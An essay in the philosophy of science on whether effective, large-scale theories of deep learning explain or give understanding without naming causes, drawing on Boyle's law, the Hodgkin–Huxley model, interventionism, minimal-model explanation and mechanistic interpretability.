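# Whether Effective Theories of Deep Learning Give Understanding When They Do Not Identify Causes

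## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Robert Boyle published his law of gases in 1662. For a fixed amount of gas at a fixed temperature, pressure multiplied by volume stays constant (PV = k), so halving the volume doubles the pressure. Boyle found this by pouring mercury into the open end of a J-shaped tube and measuring how far the air trapped in the closed end shrank. The equation has no term for molecules, and Boyle wrongly pictured air as particles at rest between tiny springs. The law still worked, at least within the pressures and temperatures that the equipment of his century could reach.

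Someone who knows only Boyle's law can work out that reducing a gas's volume by a third will raise its pressure by half, and she could design a decent pump. But she doesn't know why the product of pressure and volume stays constant, or why the law fails when the gas is compressed very hard. Some people would say she understands the gas fairly well. Others would say she has memorized a regularity, and that understanding begins with knowing what the molecules do.

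The same disagreement arises over neural networks, the trainable computing systems behind current artificial intelligence, and over deep learning, the practice of training networks with many layers. Some theories of deep learning resemble Boyle's law in that they use a few large-scale quantities to reproduce what networks do, without identifying the internal processes that cause it. Do these theories explain deep learning or only describe it, and could they give understanding either way? Here, an explanation is an account of why a phenomenon occurs, and understanding is what a person or community achieves by grasping why or how something happens. These definitions are deliberately minimal because participants in the debate disagree about what an explanation must contain and whether understanding requires one.

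### Kinds of theory

An effective theory is one deliberately limited to certain scales or conditions and stated in the few quantities that matter there. An early example is Galileo's rule that the distance a body falls is proportional to the square of the time, which works well near the Earth's surface but was not meant for the Moon's orbit. The quantities are often macroscopic variables, each of which summarizes a great many parts, as pressure summarizes the impacts of many molecules.

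An effective theory can be phenomenological or derived. A phenomenological model is adopted because it reproduces observed behaviour, without being derived from the underlying dynamics. Boyle's law was such a model in 1662. A derived theory is obtained mathematically from the underlying equations, using stated approximations. Daniel Bernoulli derived Boyle's law this way in 1738. Adding up the forces that N molecules of mass m exert on the walls of a box gives PV = Nmv²/3, where v² is the average squared speed. At a fixed temperature nothing on the right-hand side changes, so PV is constant. Halving the volume doubles the pressure because twice as many molecules strike each patch of wall every second. The derivation gives a physical meaning to the constant k in PV = k, and it contains assumptions to suspect when the law fails, such as that molecules take up no room. Whether a theory is phenomenological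 or derived therefore depends on what supports it, and the same equation can move from one class to the other.

Philosophers do not all use "phenomenological model" in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* reports that such models are commonly defined as representing only observable properties and postulating no hidden mechanism. It also reports Ernan McMullin's stricter definition, which requires the model to be independent of theory altogether, and finds that too strong. The liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus, for example, borrows surface tension from hydrodynamics and charge from electrodynamics, but nobody can derive the model from a theory. A model of a neural network can borrow equations from physics in the same way, so the lack of a derivation is a more useful criterion here than independence from theory.

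On the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organized so that they are responsible for a phenomenon. This organization distinguishes a mechanism from a mere aggregate, whose properties are sums of the properties of its parts. An ideal gas arguably fits the definition poorly. Its pressure is close to a plain sum of particle impacts, so even Bernoulli's account has parts and activities but not much organization.

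An effective theory can still identify causes. Pushing a piston into a cylinder of gas at constant temperature raises the pressure. The push is an intervention, which is a change to one variable that affects others only through that variable, made to see what depends on it. Pressure depends on volume in this sense, and Boyle's law gives the exact dependence without referring to molecules.

In *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, a commentary on a book by Robert Batterman, the philosopher James Woodward (2023) defines conditional irrelevance. Small-scale details can affect an outcome, but they are irrelevant conditional on the large-scale variables if, once those variables are fixed, any change to the details that respects the fixed values leaves the outcome the same. For example, rearranging the molecules in the cylinder without changing the volume, temperature or amount of gas does not change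 the gauge reading. In Woodward's view, the large-scale variables then contain the information about what makes a difference to the outcome, and that is the information that explains it. His own example is the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids through pressure, density and velocity, and need only a few numbers, such as viscosity, from the molecular level.

Woodward stresses that this is a matter of degree and depends on the outcome in question. The classical statistical theory of dilute gases explains much of their behavior but fails on specific heats (how much heat it takes to warm a gas by one degree), which require quantum mechanics. Many accurate formulas capture no dependence at all. For example, a barometer reading predicts a storm, but moving the needle doesn't cause one.

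### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, write it as f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and θ is the set of all the parameters. The function consists of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its incoming signals, compares the sum with a threshold, and passes a signal on. The parameters are these weights and thresholds, though people often call all of them "weights". Neurons working side by side form a layer. A network's width is the number of neurons in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers in sequence. The largest networks in 2021 already had over 100 billion parameters.

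Training starts from random weights. The trainer chooses a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training data. For each weight one can calculate how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and the list of these rates of change is the gradient. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

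new θ = old θ − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this many thousands of times.

A network with one weight illustrates the whole training procedure. Suppose the network multiplies its input by θ, and its only training example has input 2 and right answer 6. The loss is (2θ − 6)², which is zero at θ = 3, and the gradient is 8θ − 24. If θ starts at 0 and the learning rate η is 0.05, the first three steps take θ to 1.2, 1.92 and 2.352. Each step multiplies the remaining distance from 3 by 1 − 8η, which is 0.6 here. If η is above 0.25, θ overshoots 3 by more each time and never settles. One short expression therefore gives the entire course of training for this network, without any need to run it. For a network with millions of weights that interact through thresholds, there is generally no such expression.

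Trainers rarely compute the gradient on all the data at once. At each step they use a small random sample, called a batch, so the direction of movement varies randomly. This is one source of training noise. Others are dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, and corrupted labels, which are wrong answers in the training data.

Trainers ultimately want generalization, which is good performance on examples the network did not see in training. They measure it by the test loss, which is the loss computed on such examples. A network can reach nearly zero training loss by memorizing and still do badly on the test, so we need to explain why large networks so often generalize well.

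### What researchers know and what they lack

Molecules were a contested conjecture when physicists worked out the theory of gases, whereas the neurons in a network, as Roberts and Yaida point out, were put there by hand. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a physics-like theory of training called learning mechanics. They define a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule, and they write, "Nothing about the learning process is hidden." Whoever runs the training can record every weight, every gradient and every neuron's output at each step, then change one setting and run it again. Simon, Kunin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. For instance, anyone can inspect every training example, but the distribution the examples come from has been hard to characterize simply.

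A complete description of a trained network is available, but it does not seem to be enough for understanding. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. They understand the code and teach it to students. After training, they have millions of weights that fully describe the computation, but they do not feel that they grasp how it works. They think this is because meaningful understanding has, so far at least, required a compact description. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a compact set of rules for judging a position in Go. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, do not readily compress below about 100,000 free parameters, and the compressed networks are no easier for a human to read.

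That argument dates from 2019 and rests partly on how practitioners feel. Since then, researchers in mechanistic interpretability have reverse-engineered some of the computations inside trained networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cites circuit analyses of vision models and of GPT-2 small, a language model in which researchers identified the circuit that picks out the indirect object of a sentence. It also cites newer methods that extend circuit tracing to larger models. A complete account is possible for the smallest networks. *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity* (2023) works out by hand all the weights of a network for a simple geometric task and finds them consistent with the weights that training produced, though the derivation proved harder than the researchers had expected.

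Roberts and Yaida say that we already know how a network computes, but want to know why it computes one particular function and not another. A usable answer would pick out, from an unmanageable number of exact facts, the few that make the difference. This was possible for gases, but Lillicrap and Kording doubt it will be for brains, because gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose the effects of their past, while a brain cell may be unique and carry effects that go back to birth. Trained weights seem more like brain cells in this respect, since each retains some effect of the data. The doubt seems strongest for a short account of what a trained network has learned about cats. It is weaker for a quantity like test loss, which averages over thousands of examples and may not depend on much of what makes each weight distinct.

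### Three things "the cause" can mean

The complaint that a theory of deep learning does not identify causes can mean at least three things. Suppose a network that tells cats from dogs gets 95 of 100 new photographs right, and someone asks why.

One answer is the training history, which gives the network's initial weights and how each batch changed them over, say, 200,000 steps. Philosophers call this an etiological explanation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates it with the question of how children develop the capacity to recall episodes from their past. Unlike a child's history, a network's can be recorded completely and exactly, but it would be far too long for anyone to take in.

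Another answer names the factors on which the outcome depends. If training on a tenth of the photographs would have given a score of 80, but a different order of batches would still have given 95, this answer includes the amount of data and omits the order. It can therefore leave out things that really happened. *Idealisations in Economics*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, borrows the example of Boyle's law from the philosopher Michael Strevens. The standard explanation of the law uses a model in which molecules never collide with one another. Real molecules collide all the time, but the collisions don't affect whether pressure times volume stays roughly constant.

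The answer may instead be the computation inside the trained network. For example, some neurons might respond to pointed ears and others to muzzle length, and later layers might combine these signals into a decision. This is a constitutive explanation, meaning that it explains what the network does in terms of its parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for explanations of this kind. The word "mechanism" most naturally refers to this computation, but it can also refer to how data, weights and updates act on one another during training.

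Researchers already divide their work along roughly these lines. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) distinguishes studying a network's behaviour from studying its generating factors, such as training settings, and from studying the resulting weights. It describes the relation between generating factors and performance as highly non-linear and indirect, so the training code alone does not show which factors matter.

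Even in ordinary cases, an account can give one of the three answers without giving the others. Two training runs of the cat-and-dog network from different random starts will differ at every step and end with different weights, but their scores may be nearly equal. An account based on the amount of data would then apply to both runs without describing the inside of either network. A perfect map of the computation in one network would show which neurons do the recognizing, but not whether twice as many photographs would have helped. Similarly, Boyle's law gives a factor on which a gas's pressure depends without describing the gas's history or parts.

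### Understanding a network and understanding with one

A meteorologist might train a network on weather records to learn about storms. What she learns depends on how the network's predictions connect to the atmosphere. The philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that an opaque model can still give understanding concerns this kind of use. Someone studying deep learning wants to understand the network itself, such as why it learned at this rate, why it generalized, and what it would have done with half the width. The meteorologist may learn something true about storms even if she cannot explain the network's training, and a theorist who knows nothing about the weather may predict the network's test loss to two decimal places.

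## Whether an explanation must name causes

In the 1950s many philosophers held that to explain a phenomenon is to show that it follows from laws of nature. Carl Hempel gave this view its standard form, beginning with a 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim. For Hempel, an explanation is an argument that derives the phenomenon from true premises, which include at least one law and statements of the particular conditions. Philosophers call this the covering-law model.

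Boyle's law fits Hempel's model. From the law and the fact that someone has halved a gas's volume, one can deduce that the pressure doubled, and Hempel would count that deduction as an explanation. By the same standard, a theory of deep learning could explain observed behaviour if its equations were true and general enough to count as laws, and if the behaviour followed from them. Identifying causes as well would make no difference to whether the theory counted as an explanation.

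### The flagpole and the barometer

A flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow 10 metres long when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and the deduction seems to explain the length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the angle, and this deduction also meets Hempel's conditions for an explanation. But the pole is 10 metres high because somebody built it that way, not because of its shadow.

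The barometer is a problem for a different reason. Its reading predicts a storm but doesn't cause it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Siegel and Craver (2023) point out in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that the storm would arrive even if someone had destroyed every barometer.

Carl Craver had earlier made a related point about the pendulum in *When mechanistic models explain*. The equation T = 2π√(L/g) relates the time of one swing, T, to the pendulum's length, L, and the strength of gravity, g. It can be solved for either T or L, but lengthening the pendulum slows the swing, and not the reverse. The equation doesn't specify this causal direction, so it has to come from somewhere else.

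The argument against Hempel, then, is this:

- If deduction from laws and conditions were enough for an explanation, the shadow would explain the height of the flagpole and the barometer would explain the storm.
- The shadow doesn't explain the height, and the barometer doesn't explain the storm.
- So deduction from laws and conditions is not enough.

A defender of Hempel could insist that the shadow does explain the height, and that we are reluctant to say so out of habit. Craver concedes that neither intuition nor the history of science can settle whether a merely predictive model counts as an explanation, since a determined opponent can maintain that Ptolemy's epicycles did explain the motions of the planets. He defends the distinction on the practical ground that explanations are more useful for control than merely predictive models, because they reveal the conditions under which a known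 regularity would change or break down.

As evidence, he cites the psychologist Daniel Povinelli's experiments in which chimpanzees had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. When Povinelli put a trap in the floor of the tube, only three of seven chimpanzees learned to push the peanut away from it. He then turned the tube over, so that the trap sat harmlessly on top, and those three still inserted the stick at the end farthest from the peanut, which showed that they had learned a rule without understanding why it worked.

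This shows the value of knowing what depends on what, but that knowledge may not have to concern hidden parts. A chimpanzee that understood that peanuts fall into holes beneath them would have coped with the inverted tube, even without a theory of gravity.

### The demand for a mechanism

Mechanists such as Craver think that explaining how a system behaves means describing the mechanism responsible. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this into a test for mathematical models, the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. It requires the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to parts, activities, properties or organizational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies among the variables to correspond to causal relations among those things. They argue that a model that fails this test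 describes the phenomenon without explaining it.

How much of the mechanism a model must include is disputed. *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, a critique of the 3M requirement, attributes to Kaplan and Craver the further claim that a model explains better the more relevant detail it includes. Siegel and Craver reject that reading. They say 3M requires only some information about the mechanism, enough to distinguish an explanation from what they call a phenomenal model, which gives a system's inputs and outputs but nothing about its insides. A phenomenal model differs slightly from a phenomenological model, whose variables may still correspond to real parts of the system.

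Craver's own test case is a set of equations that Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, published for the action potential, the brief electrical spike with which a nerve cell sends a signal. They worked on the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre thick enough to take electrodes. At rest the inside of a nerve cell is typically 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During a spike, sodium ions rush in and the voltage climbs to about +35 millivolts, then potassium ions flow out and it drops back. The equation for the total current I across the membrane has four terms:

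I = C·dV/dt + gK·n⁴·(V − VK) + gNa·m³h·(V − VNa) + gL·(V − VL)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The other three are the currents carried by potassium, sodium and the remaining ions. Each ionic current follows Ohm's law. It equals a conductance (how easily that ion crosses) times a driving force (how far the voltage V is from the value at which that ion would stop flowing). The constants gK and gNa are the membrane's maximum conductances for potassium and sodium. The variables n, m and h range from 0 to 1, and n⁴ and m³h are the fractions of those maximums available at any moment.

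Hodgkin and Huxley saw little hope of calculating those fractions from first principles, so they fitted them. When they suddenly shifted the voltage and held it, the potassium conductance rose after a delay, but when they restored the resting voltage, it fell without one. They reproduced both curves by letting n obey dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn and making the conductance proportional to n⁴. The conductance then rises from zero as (1 − e^(−t/τ))⁴ and falls as e^(−4t/τ), where τ sets the timescale. After a tenth of τ, the rise is less than 0.01 per cent complete, while the fall is already a third complete. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the delay better, but they judged the improvement not worth the complication. They also chose formulas for the rates α and β to fit the data. For β they used 0.125·e^(V/80) per millisecond, with V in millivolts from rest, because that curve ran close to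 their measured points.

With these pieces in place the equations reproduced the shape, size and timing of the spike, and much else, with an accuracy that physiology had not seen before. In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, Craver describes the model as an apparent dream case for the covering-law view. It contains laws of physics and chemistry, and the features of the spike follow from it. He thinks that it nevertheless fails to explain the spike:

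- A model explains how a system does something only if it describes the parts and activities that produce the behaviour.
- The equations for n, m and h give the time course of the conductance changes without describing anything that produces them.
- So the equations, taken by themselves, do not explain the action potential.

Craver can cite Hodgkin and Huxley themselves in support. They offered a physical picture in which potassium crosses the membrane only where four particles have moved into position, so that n⁴ would be the chance of finding all four there. But they warned that this picture was unlikely to be correct. Near the end of their paper, they denied that the fit showed their equations to be "anything more than an empirical description", and added that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted just as well. According to Craver, the explanation came later,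 when biologists identified ion channels, proteins that open and close pores in the membrane. As late as the early 1970s, prominent scientists at the annual meetings of the Biophysical Society would ask that anyone who used the word "channel" first declare that it had no mechanistic implications.

He credits Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 work with what he calls a mechanism sketch, a partial account with acknowledged gaps, because they already knew that flows of ions produce the spike.

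### Two replies on behalf of the equations

Weber (2006), in *Causes without Mechanisms*, rejects Craver's premise that a causal explanation must describe a mechanism. He argues that the model is an explanation despite the fitting and the false guesses about particles, because it passes two other tests. Its generalizations are invariant, meaning they still hold when someone intervenes on the quantities in them. The model is also modular, meaning someone can disturb one of the relationships it describes without changing the others.

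The experiments support him on both points. Hodgkin and Huxley held the voltage at chosen values and measured how the conductances responded, and they could manipulate the sodium and potassium currents separately. They also intervened to find out which variable was in control, by lowering the sodium concentration outside the axon. The sodium current reversed direction but followed the same time course as before. They took this as evidence that the permeability depends on the voltage and not on the current. Their experiments had therefore settled which variable was the cause, although Craver is right that an equation alone doesn't settle this, as the pendulum shows.

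Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, concedes much more to the mechanists but disputes Craver's claim that the equations describe no underlying mechanism. He distinguishes a sketch, which leaves out something that would improve the explanation, from an abstraction, which leaves out details because they make no difference to what is being explained. In Levy's view, Hodgkin and Huxley relied on a very simple picture of the membrane, in which there are many gates, each gate is open or shut, voltage sets the probability that it is open, and no gate affects another. The fractions n⁴ and m³h are then the proportions of gates that are open.

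This picture is enough to connect the behaviour of the molecules with that of the cell. Suppose a patch of membrane has 10,000 gates, each open with probability one half. On average 5,000 will be open, and the number will typically vary by about 50, or 1 per cent. With 100 gates the typical variation would be 10 per cent. A large membrane therefore has a smooth and nearly predictable conductance even though each gate opens and closes at random, and this holds whatever the gates are made of.

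Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence that gates control the axon's conductance. Warming the axon made the conductance rise faster but had relatively little effect on its maximum, as expected if heat sped up the gates without adding more of them. They also ruled out a rival theory in which carrier molecules take sodium across the membrane, because the carriers would have produced an outward current that never appeared. Around 1980 Sigworth and Neher recorded the current through single sodium channels. The current switched on and off at random, but the sum of several hundred records was a smooth curve like that of a whole cell. They did not know the structure of the channel protein, so biologists confirmed the gating picture before they had the molecular details that Craver considers necessary.

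Levy also notices that Craver's favourite quotation from Hodgkin and Huxley stops early. They go on to say that voltage-dependent permeability changes are "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" that their equations had fitted. The two remarks are consistent if one is about why the permeability changes with voltage and the other is about why the voltage spikes. The voltage spikes because the permeability to sodium and then to potassium changes with the voltage in the way their equations describe. In 1952 nobody knew why the permeability changes with voltage. Craver seems right about the permeability and Levy about the spike, so I think a model can explain one phenomenon by means of a regularity that it leaves unexplained.

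### When a large-scale variable is itself a cause

Weber's two tests come from James Woodward, whose interventionism defines causes by what would happen under manipulation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) states that, on this view, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable in the system stays fixed. Explaining Y then means saying how it would have differed if its causes had been different. This account gives the right answer for both the flagpole and the barometer. For instance, sawing the pole in half shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp does not change the pole.

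Nothing in the definition limits X to small things, and Woodward's case for large-scale causes depends on that:

- X causes Y if intervening on X would change Y.
- An account of how Y would change under such interventions explains Y.
- The gas laws give this information about pressure, volume and temperature without describing molecules.
- So a theory can explain without describing a mechanism.

Earlier causal theorists would have rejected this definition of cause. Wesley Salmon thought that causation requires an unbroken chain of processes exchanging quantities such as energy and momentum. The molecules in a gas carry those quantities, so he denied that the gas law explains anything.

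Craver does not follow Salmon, and Siegel and Craver argue that the dispute between mechanists and interventionists is largely a misunderstanding. In their example, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, helps to explain why it popped, because we can use it to estimate roughly how much smaller the balloon would have been at a lower temperature. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates the question in symbols. It answers that question no better than the doctor in Molière's comedy explains why opium puts people to sleep when he says it has a dormitive virtue. For Siegel and Craver, a model explains a phenomenon if it describes either an earlier cause or a relevant feature of the underlying mechanism, and which of these we need depends on what we asked.

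That concession means that a leading mechanist accepts explanations by large-scale variables, at least for particular events. He still denies that a dependency can explain itself. Woodward doesn't need to claim that it can, and he could add that some other large-scale fact might explain the dependency. The remaining disagreement is over models that abstract heavily. Woodward's example is a simple network model of how people retrieve a whole memory from a fragment, and he says it is explanatory if it captures the real dependencies among neural structures. Siegel and Craver agree that it is explanatory if it represents how the brain's parts are organized, even without details of the parts. If it only matches cues to recollections, they count it as a redescription.

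### Explaining by showing what doesn't matter

In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that some explanations don't work by describing causes. One of their examples is a lattice gas, a simulation in which particles hop along the lines of a grid and change direction when they meet, under a few rules that conserve their number and total momentum. No real fluid consists of such particles, but when we average over very many of them, they flow through a simulated pipe as water does, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls, with speeds that form a parabola.

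Batterman and Rice say that the lattice gas can help to explain real fluids because a mathematical argument (in physics, often one that uses renormalization) shows that a large class of systems must flow alike, whatever their small-scale details. Water and the lattice gas both belong to that class. They do share some features, such as conservation of momentum. In Batterman and Rice's view, however, a list of shared features is not yet an explanation, because we would still need to know why these features are enough and why the rest can vary freely. Their argument goes roughly like this:

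- Fluids made of very different molecules flow alike, and we can ask why.
- Describing the mechanism in each fluid doesn't answer the question, because the mechanisms differ.
- Demonstrating that the differences have no effect on the flow does answer it.
- Such a demonstration explains by eliminating details, and not by describing the causes of the flow.
- So some explanations do not work by naming causes.

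A mechanist can dispute that the mechanisms differ, since they may be the same when described coarsely enough, just as Levy's gates are the same whatever their molecular structure. An interventionist will probably object to the distinction between eliminating details and describing causes. By Woodward's notion of conditional irrelevance, anyone who learns which details can be eliminated also learns which variables the flow depends on, and that is causal information.

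Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, describes a case of this kind from a field central to the mechanists' account. Some neurons start firing very slowly when the input current crosses a threshold and speed up smoothly as it grows, while others jump straight to a high rate. Neurons of the first type can have quite different ion channels, but mathematicians have shown that detailed models of them all reduce, near the threshold, to one simple equation. Ross argues that this reduction explains why the neurons behave alike, and that the explanation fits Batterman's account but not the mechanist framework.

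In a 2015 reply to Batterman and Rice, Marc Lange objected that membership in a class is symmetrical. If the lattice gas explains the behaviour of water because both belong to the same class, then water should equally explain the behaviour of the lattice gas, and one real fluid should explain another. The flagpole example raises a similar problem, since a relation that ran both ways could not account for an explanation that runs one way. Lange also doubted that Batterman and Rice had avoided relying on common features, because the features that members of the class share still seem to explain their behaviour.

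Travis McKenna answered in 2021 that Lange had mistaken what such explanations explain. They are meant to account for a pattern across the whole class, rather than for one target system by means of one special model, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that the members stand in a symmetrical relation. This seems a good answer to the charge of symmetry, but it leaves open why a particular pipe carries water at a particular speed. Explaining that requires pressure and viscosity. The objection about common features also still holds to some extent, because an argument that the details don't matter has to start from some assumptions about the systems, and those assumptions are features that the systems share.

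### The demand applied to neural networks

Several philosophers have applied the mechanist demand to deep learning. Millière and Buckner contrast mechanistic explanations with models that only redescribe a phenomenon and with explanations that subsume it under laws. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they think that a complete mathematical description of a network is not enough. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the claim that a language model "just" multiplies matrices or predicts the next word.

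A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and people who think explanations must name causes draw a similar distinction inside a neural network. Researchers often train a probe, a small separate classifier, to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes.

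Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), uses terms from the philosophy of biology to describe how researchers search for such mechanisms. In decomposition, they break a task such as recognizing a face into simpler operations, such as detecting edges, eyes and noses. In localization, they find the components of the network that perform these operations, which are often groups of neurons because single neurons tend to make little sense in isolation. In recomposition, they put the pieces back together in a working model. Rabiza gives the example of Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, who traced how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves and then rebuilt the algorithm they had inferred in a new network. Rebuilding is a demanding test, because an account with a missing step would probably fail when run. Rabiza argues for the strategy in general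 on the grounds that it succeeded in biology and that networks resemble brains in some ways. This is a reason to try it, but it doesn't show that every question about networks needs a mechanistic answer.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the strictest version of this requirement. It requires explanations to concern the network itself, refer to things really present in it, trace causes step by step, and be falsifiable. It calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activity layer by layer. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another computes 100 × 101 / 2. Both print 5050, but a correct description of how one works would be false of the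 other.

Put as an argument, the case looks like this:

- To explain a trained network's ability is to say how the network produces the right outputs.
- Quite different computations can produce the same outputs.
- So an account that matches only the outputs does not explain the ability.

This argument about abilities is hard to fault, and an interventionist can accept all of it. But it runs into trouble if someone extends it to everything worth explaining about deep learning. Suppose that a training run failed because the learning rate was too high, as happens in the one-weight network when η is above 0.25. The high learning rate explains the failure, and lowering it would have prevented the failure. The learning rate is therefore a cause by the definition Millière and Buckner adopt, although nobody has said what the trained network computes. They also write that mechanisms reveal opportunities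 for control in a way that law-based explanations do not. That seems too strong as a general claim, since Anna needs only a gas law to keep her next balloon intact.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also explicitly assume what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalize. They argue that the mechanistic project would be intractable without it. If the conjecture were false for some large network, the demand for a step-by-step explanation would still make sense, but no person could meet it.

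### What each view would require of an effective theory

Suppose that, according to some theory, a network's final test loss depends on the learning rate η and the batch size B only through their ratio, η/B. Training with η = 0.1 and B = 100 should then end at the same loss as training with η = 0.2 and B = 200. Suppose also that the theory fits many past runs.

On Hempel's account, the relation explains the loss of a given run if it is a true law and the loss follows from it. A fitted formula would qualify if it held generally, but not if it only summarized one laboratory's runs.

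An interventionist would want new training runs in which the experimenter changes the ratio, keeps the architecture, the data and the amount of training fixed, and finds that the loss moves by the predicted amount. A theory can predict well and still fail this test. Another researcher might find that the overall size of the weights predicts test loss just as well as the ratio does. But if the network's neurons pass on positive sums unchanged and block negative ones, one can change that size without changing any output, by doubling the weights and the threshold going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out of it. The loss then stays the same, so here the size of the weights is more like a barometer reading, which predicts a storm without causing it.

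On Siegel and Craver's view, the theory that passed this test could explain why one run ended with a higher loss than another, but not why loss depends on the ratio unless its variables corresponded to something in the training process. Small batches give noisier gradients, and a higher learning rate amplifies the noise, so the ratio might measure how strong random movement is relative to steady descent. Levy would not insist on tracking individual weights if independent evidence showed that their random movements combine in a simple way.

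Batterman and Rice would care most about whether the same relation appeared in networks with quite different architectures. If it appeared in ten of them, they would still want an argument, presumably a mathematical one, that shows why the differences between architectures do not affect the relation.

The theory could not meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard even if all its predictions were right, because it has no intermediate steps to compare with the activity in the network's layers. Its developers left the layers out on purpose.

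## Whether there can be understanding without a causal explanation

Suppose a mechanist has convinced a researcher that the relation between test loss and the ratio η/B does not explain why a network's loss depends on that ratio. She can still use the relation. If new hardware forces her to double the batch size, she doubles the learning rate too and expects the same final loss. A colleague who has never seen the relation has to guess and train again. She seems to understand something about the network that he doesn't. Some philosophers would deny this because they think understanding always requires an explanation.

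### Grasping a correct explanation

Michael Strevens argues in *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013) that a person understands why something happens only if she grasps a correct explanation of it. She can fall short because her explanation is wrong, or because she has the right one but doesn't grasp it. For example, a pupil who recites that the Moon's gravity causes the tides but expects one high tide a day instead of two has grasped little of the explanation.

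Philosophers have tried to define grasping by what a person can do. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, gives Alison Hills's list of these abilities. Someone who understands that p happened because of q can follow another person's explanation of p and put it in her own words. She can infer p from q, and she can name q when someone tells her p. She can also do both for a slightly different case, in which q′ leads to p′. A user of Boyle's law does well on this list. At a fixed temperature, she can infer that the pressure will triple if the volume falls to a third, and that the volume fell to a quarter if the pressure has quadrupled. But Hills also requires a correct belief that q explains p, so having these abilities doesn't show whether Boyle's law is an explanation.

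Kareem Khalifa agrees that understanding why something happens depends on explanation, but he treats understanding as a matter of degree. A phenomenon usually has many correct explanations, and he calls these and the relations between them its explanatory nexus. A person understands the phenomenon better if she grasps more of the nexus, or if her grasp comes closer to scientific knowledge of it. On this view, Bernoulli understood the pressure of a gas better than Boyle did, but Boyle may still have understood it a little.

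Even if these views are right, an effective theory may still give understanding. If Woodward is right that we can explain an outcome by showing what it depends on, then the researcher grasps a correct explanation of why one run ended with a higher loss than another, and she meets Strevens's requirement for that question. If Batterman and Rice are right that some explanations work by eliminating details, there can be understanding without a causal explanation, even if understanding always requires an explanation of some kind.

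Strevens also holds that a person understands a theory if she can construct, or at least follow, the explanations it would provide if it were true. An astronomer can therefore understand Ptolemy's theory without learning from it why the planets move as they do. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, draws the same distinction between understanding a theory and understanding a phenomenon for neuroscientists, and adds that one can fully understand and use an incorrect theory. In her view, Lillicrap and Kording's demand for a compact description concerns understanding a theory, not a phenomenon. She warns that the true explanation of some phenomena might be complex, in which case a preference for simple theories could lead researchers away from it.

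### Lipton's cases

Peter Lipton argued against the explanatory view in "Understanding without Explanation" (2009). He identified understanding with the benefits that a good explanation brings, such as knowledge of causes, of what had to happen, and of how different phenomena fit together. He then described people who get one of these benefits from something other than an explanation.

One of Lipton's examples is retrograde motion. Seen from the Earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop, move backwards for a couple of months, and then move forwards again. Someone who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can see that this happens when the Earth overtakes Mars on the inside. She may not be able to put what she has learned into words. Lipton thought that an explanation has to be something a person can state, so on his view she would then know the cause without having an explanation.

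Strevens could reply that she has grasped the explanation and just can't put it into words. That seems fair, since it matters little whether we reserve the word "explanation" for things people say.

Lipton's use of Galileo is harder to answer. Suppose that heavier bodies fall faster, and that a light stone is tied to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Since it can't do both, weight must make no difference to how fast bodies fall. The argument gives us a sense of why this could not have been otherwise, but it describes no cause of falling, and Lipton denied that it was an explanation.

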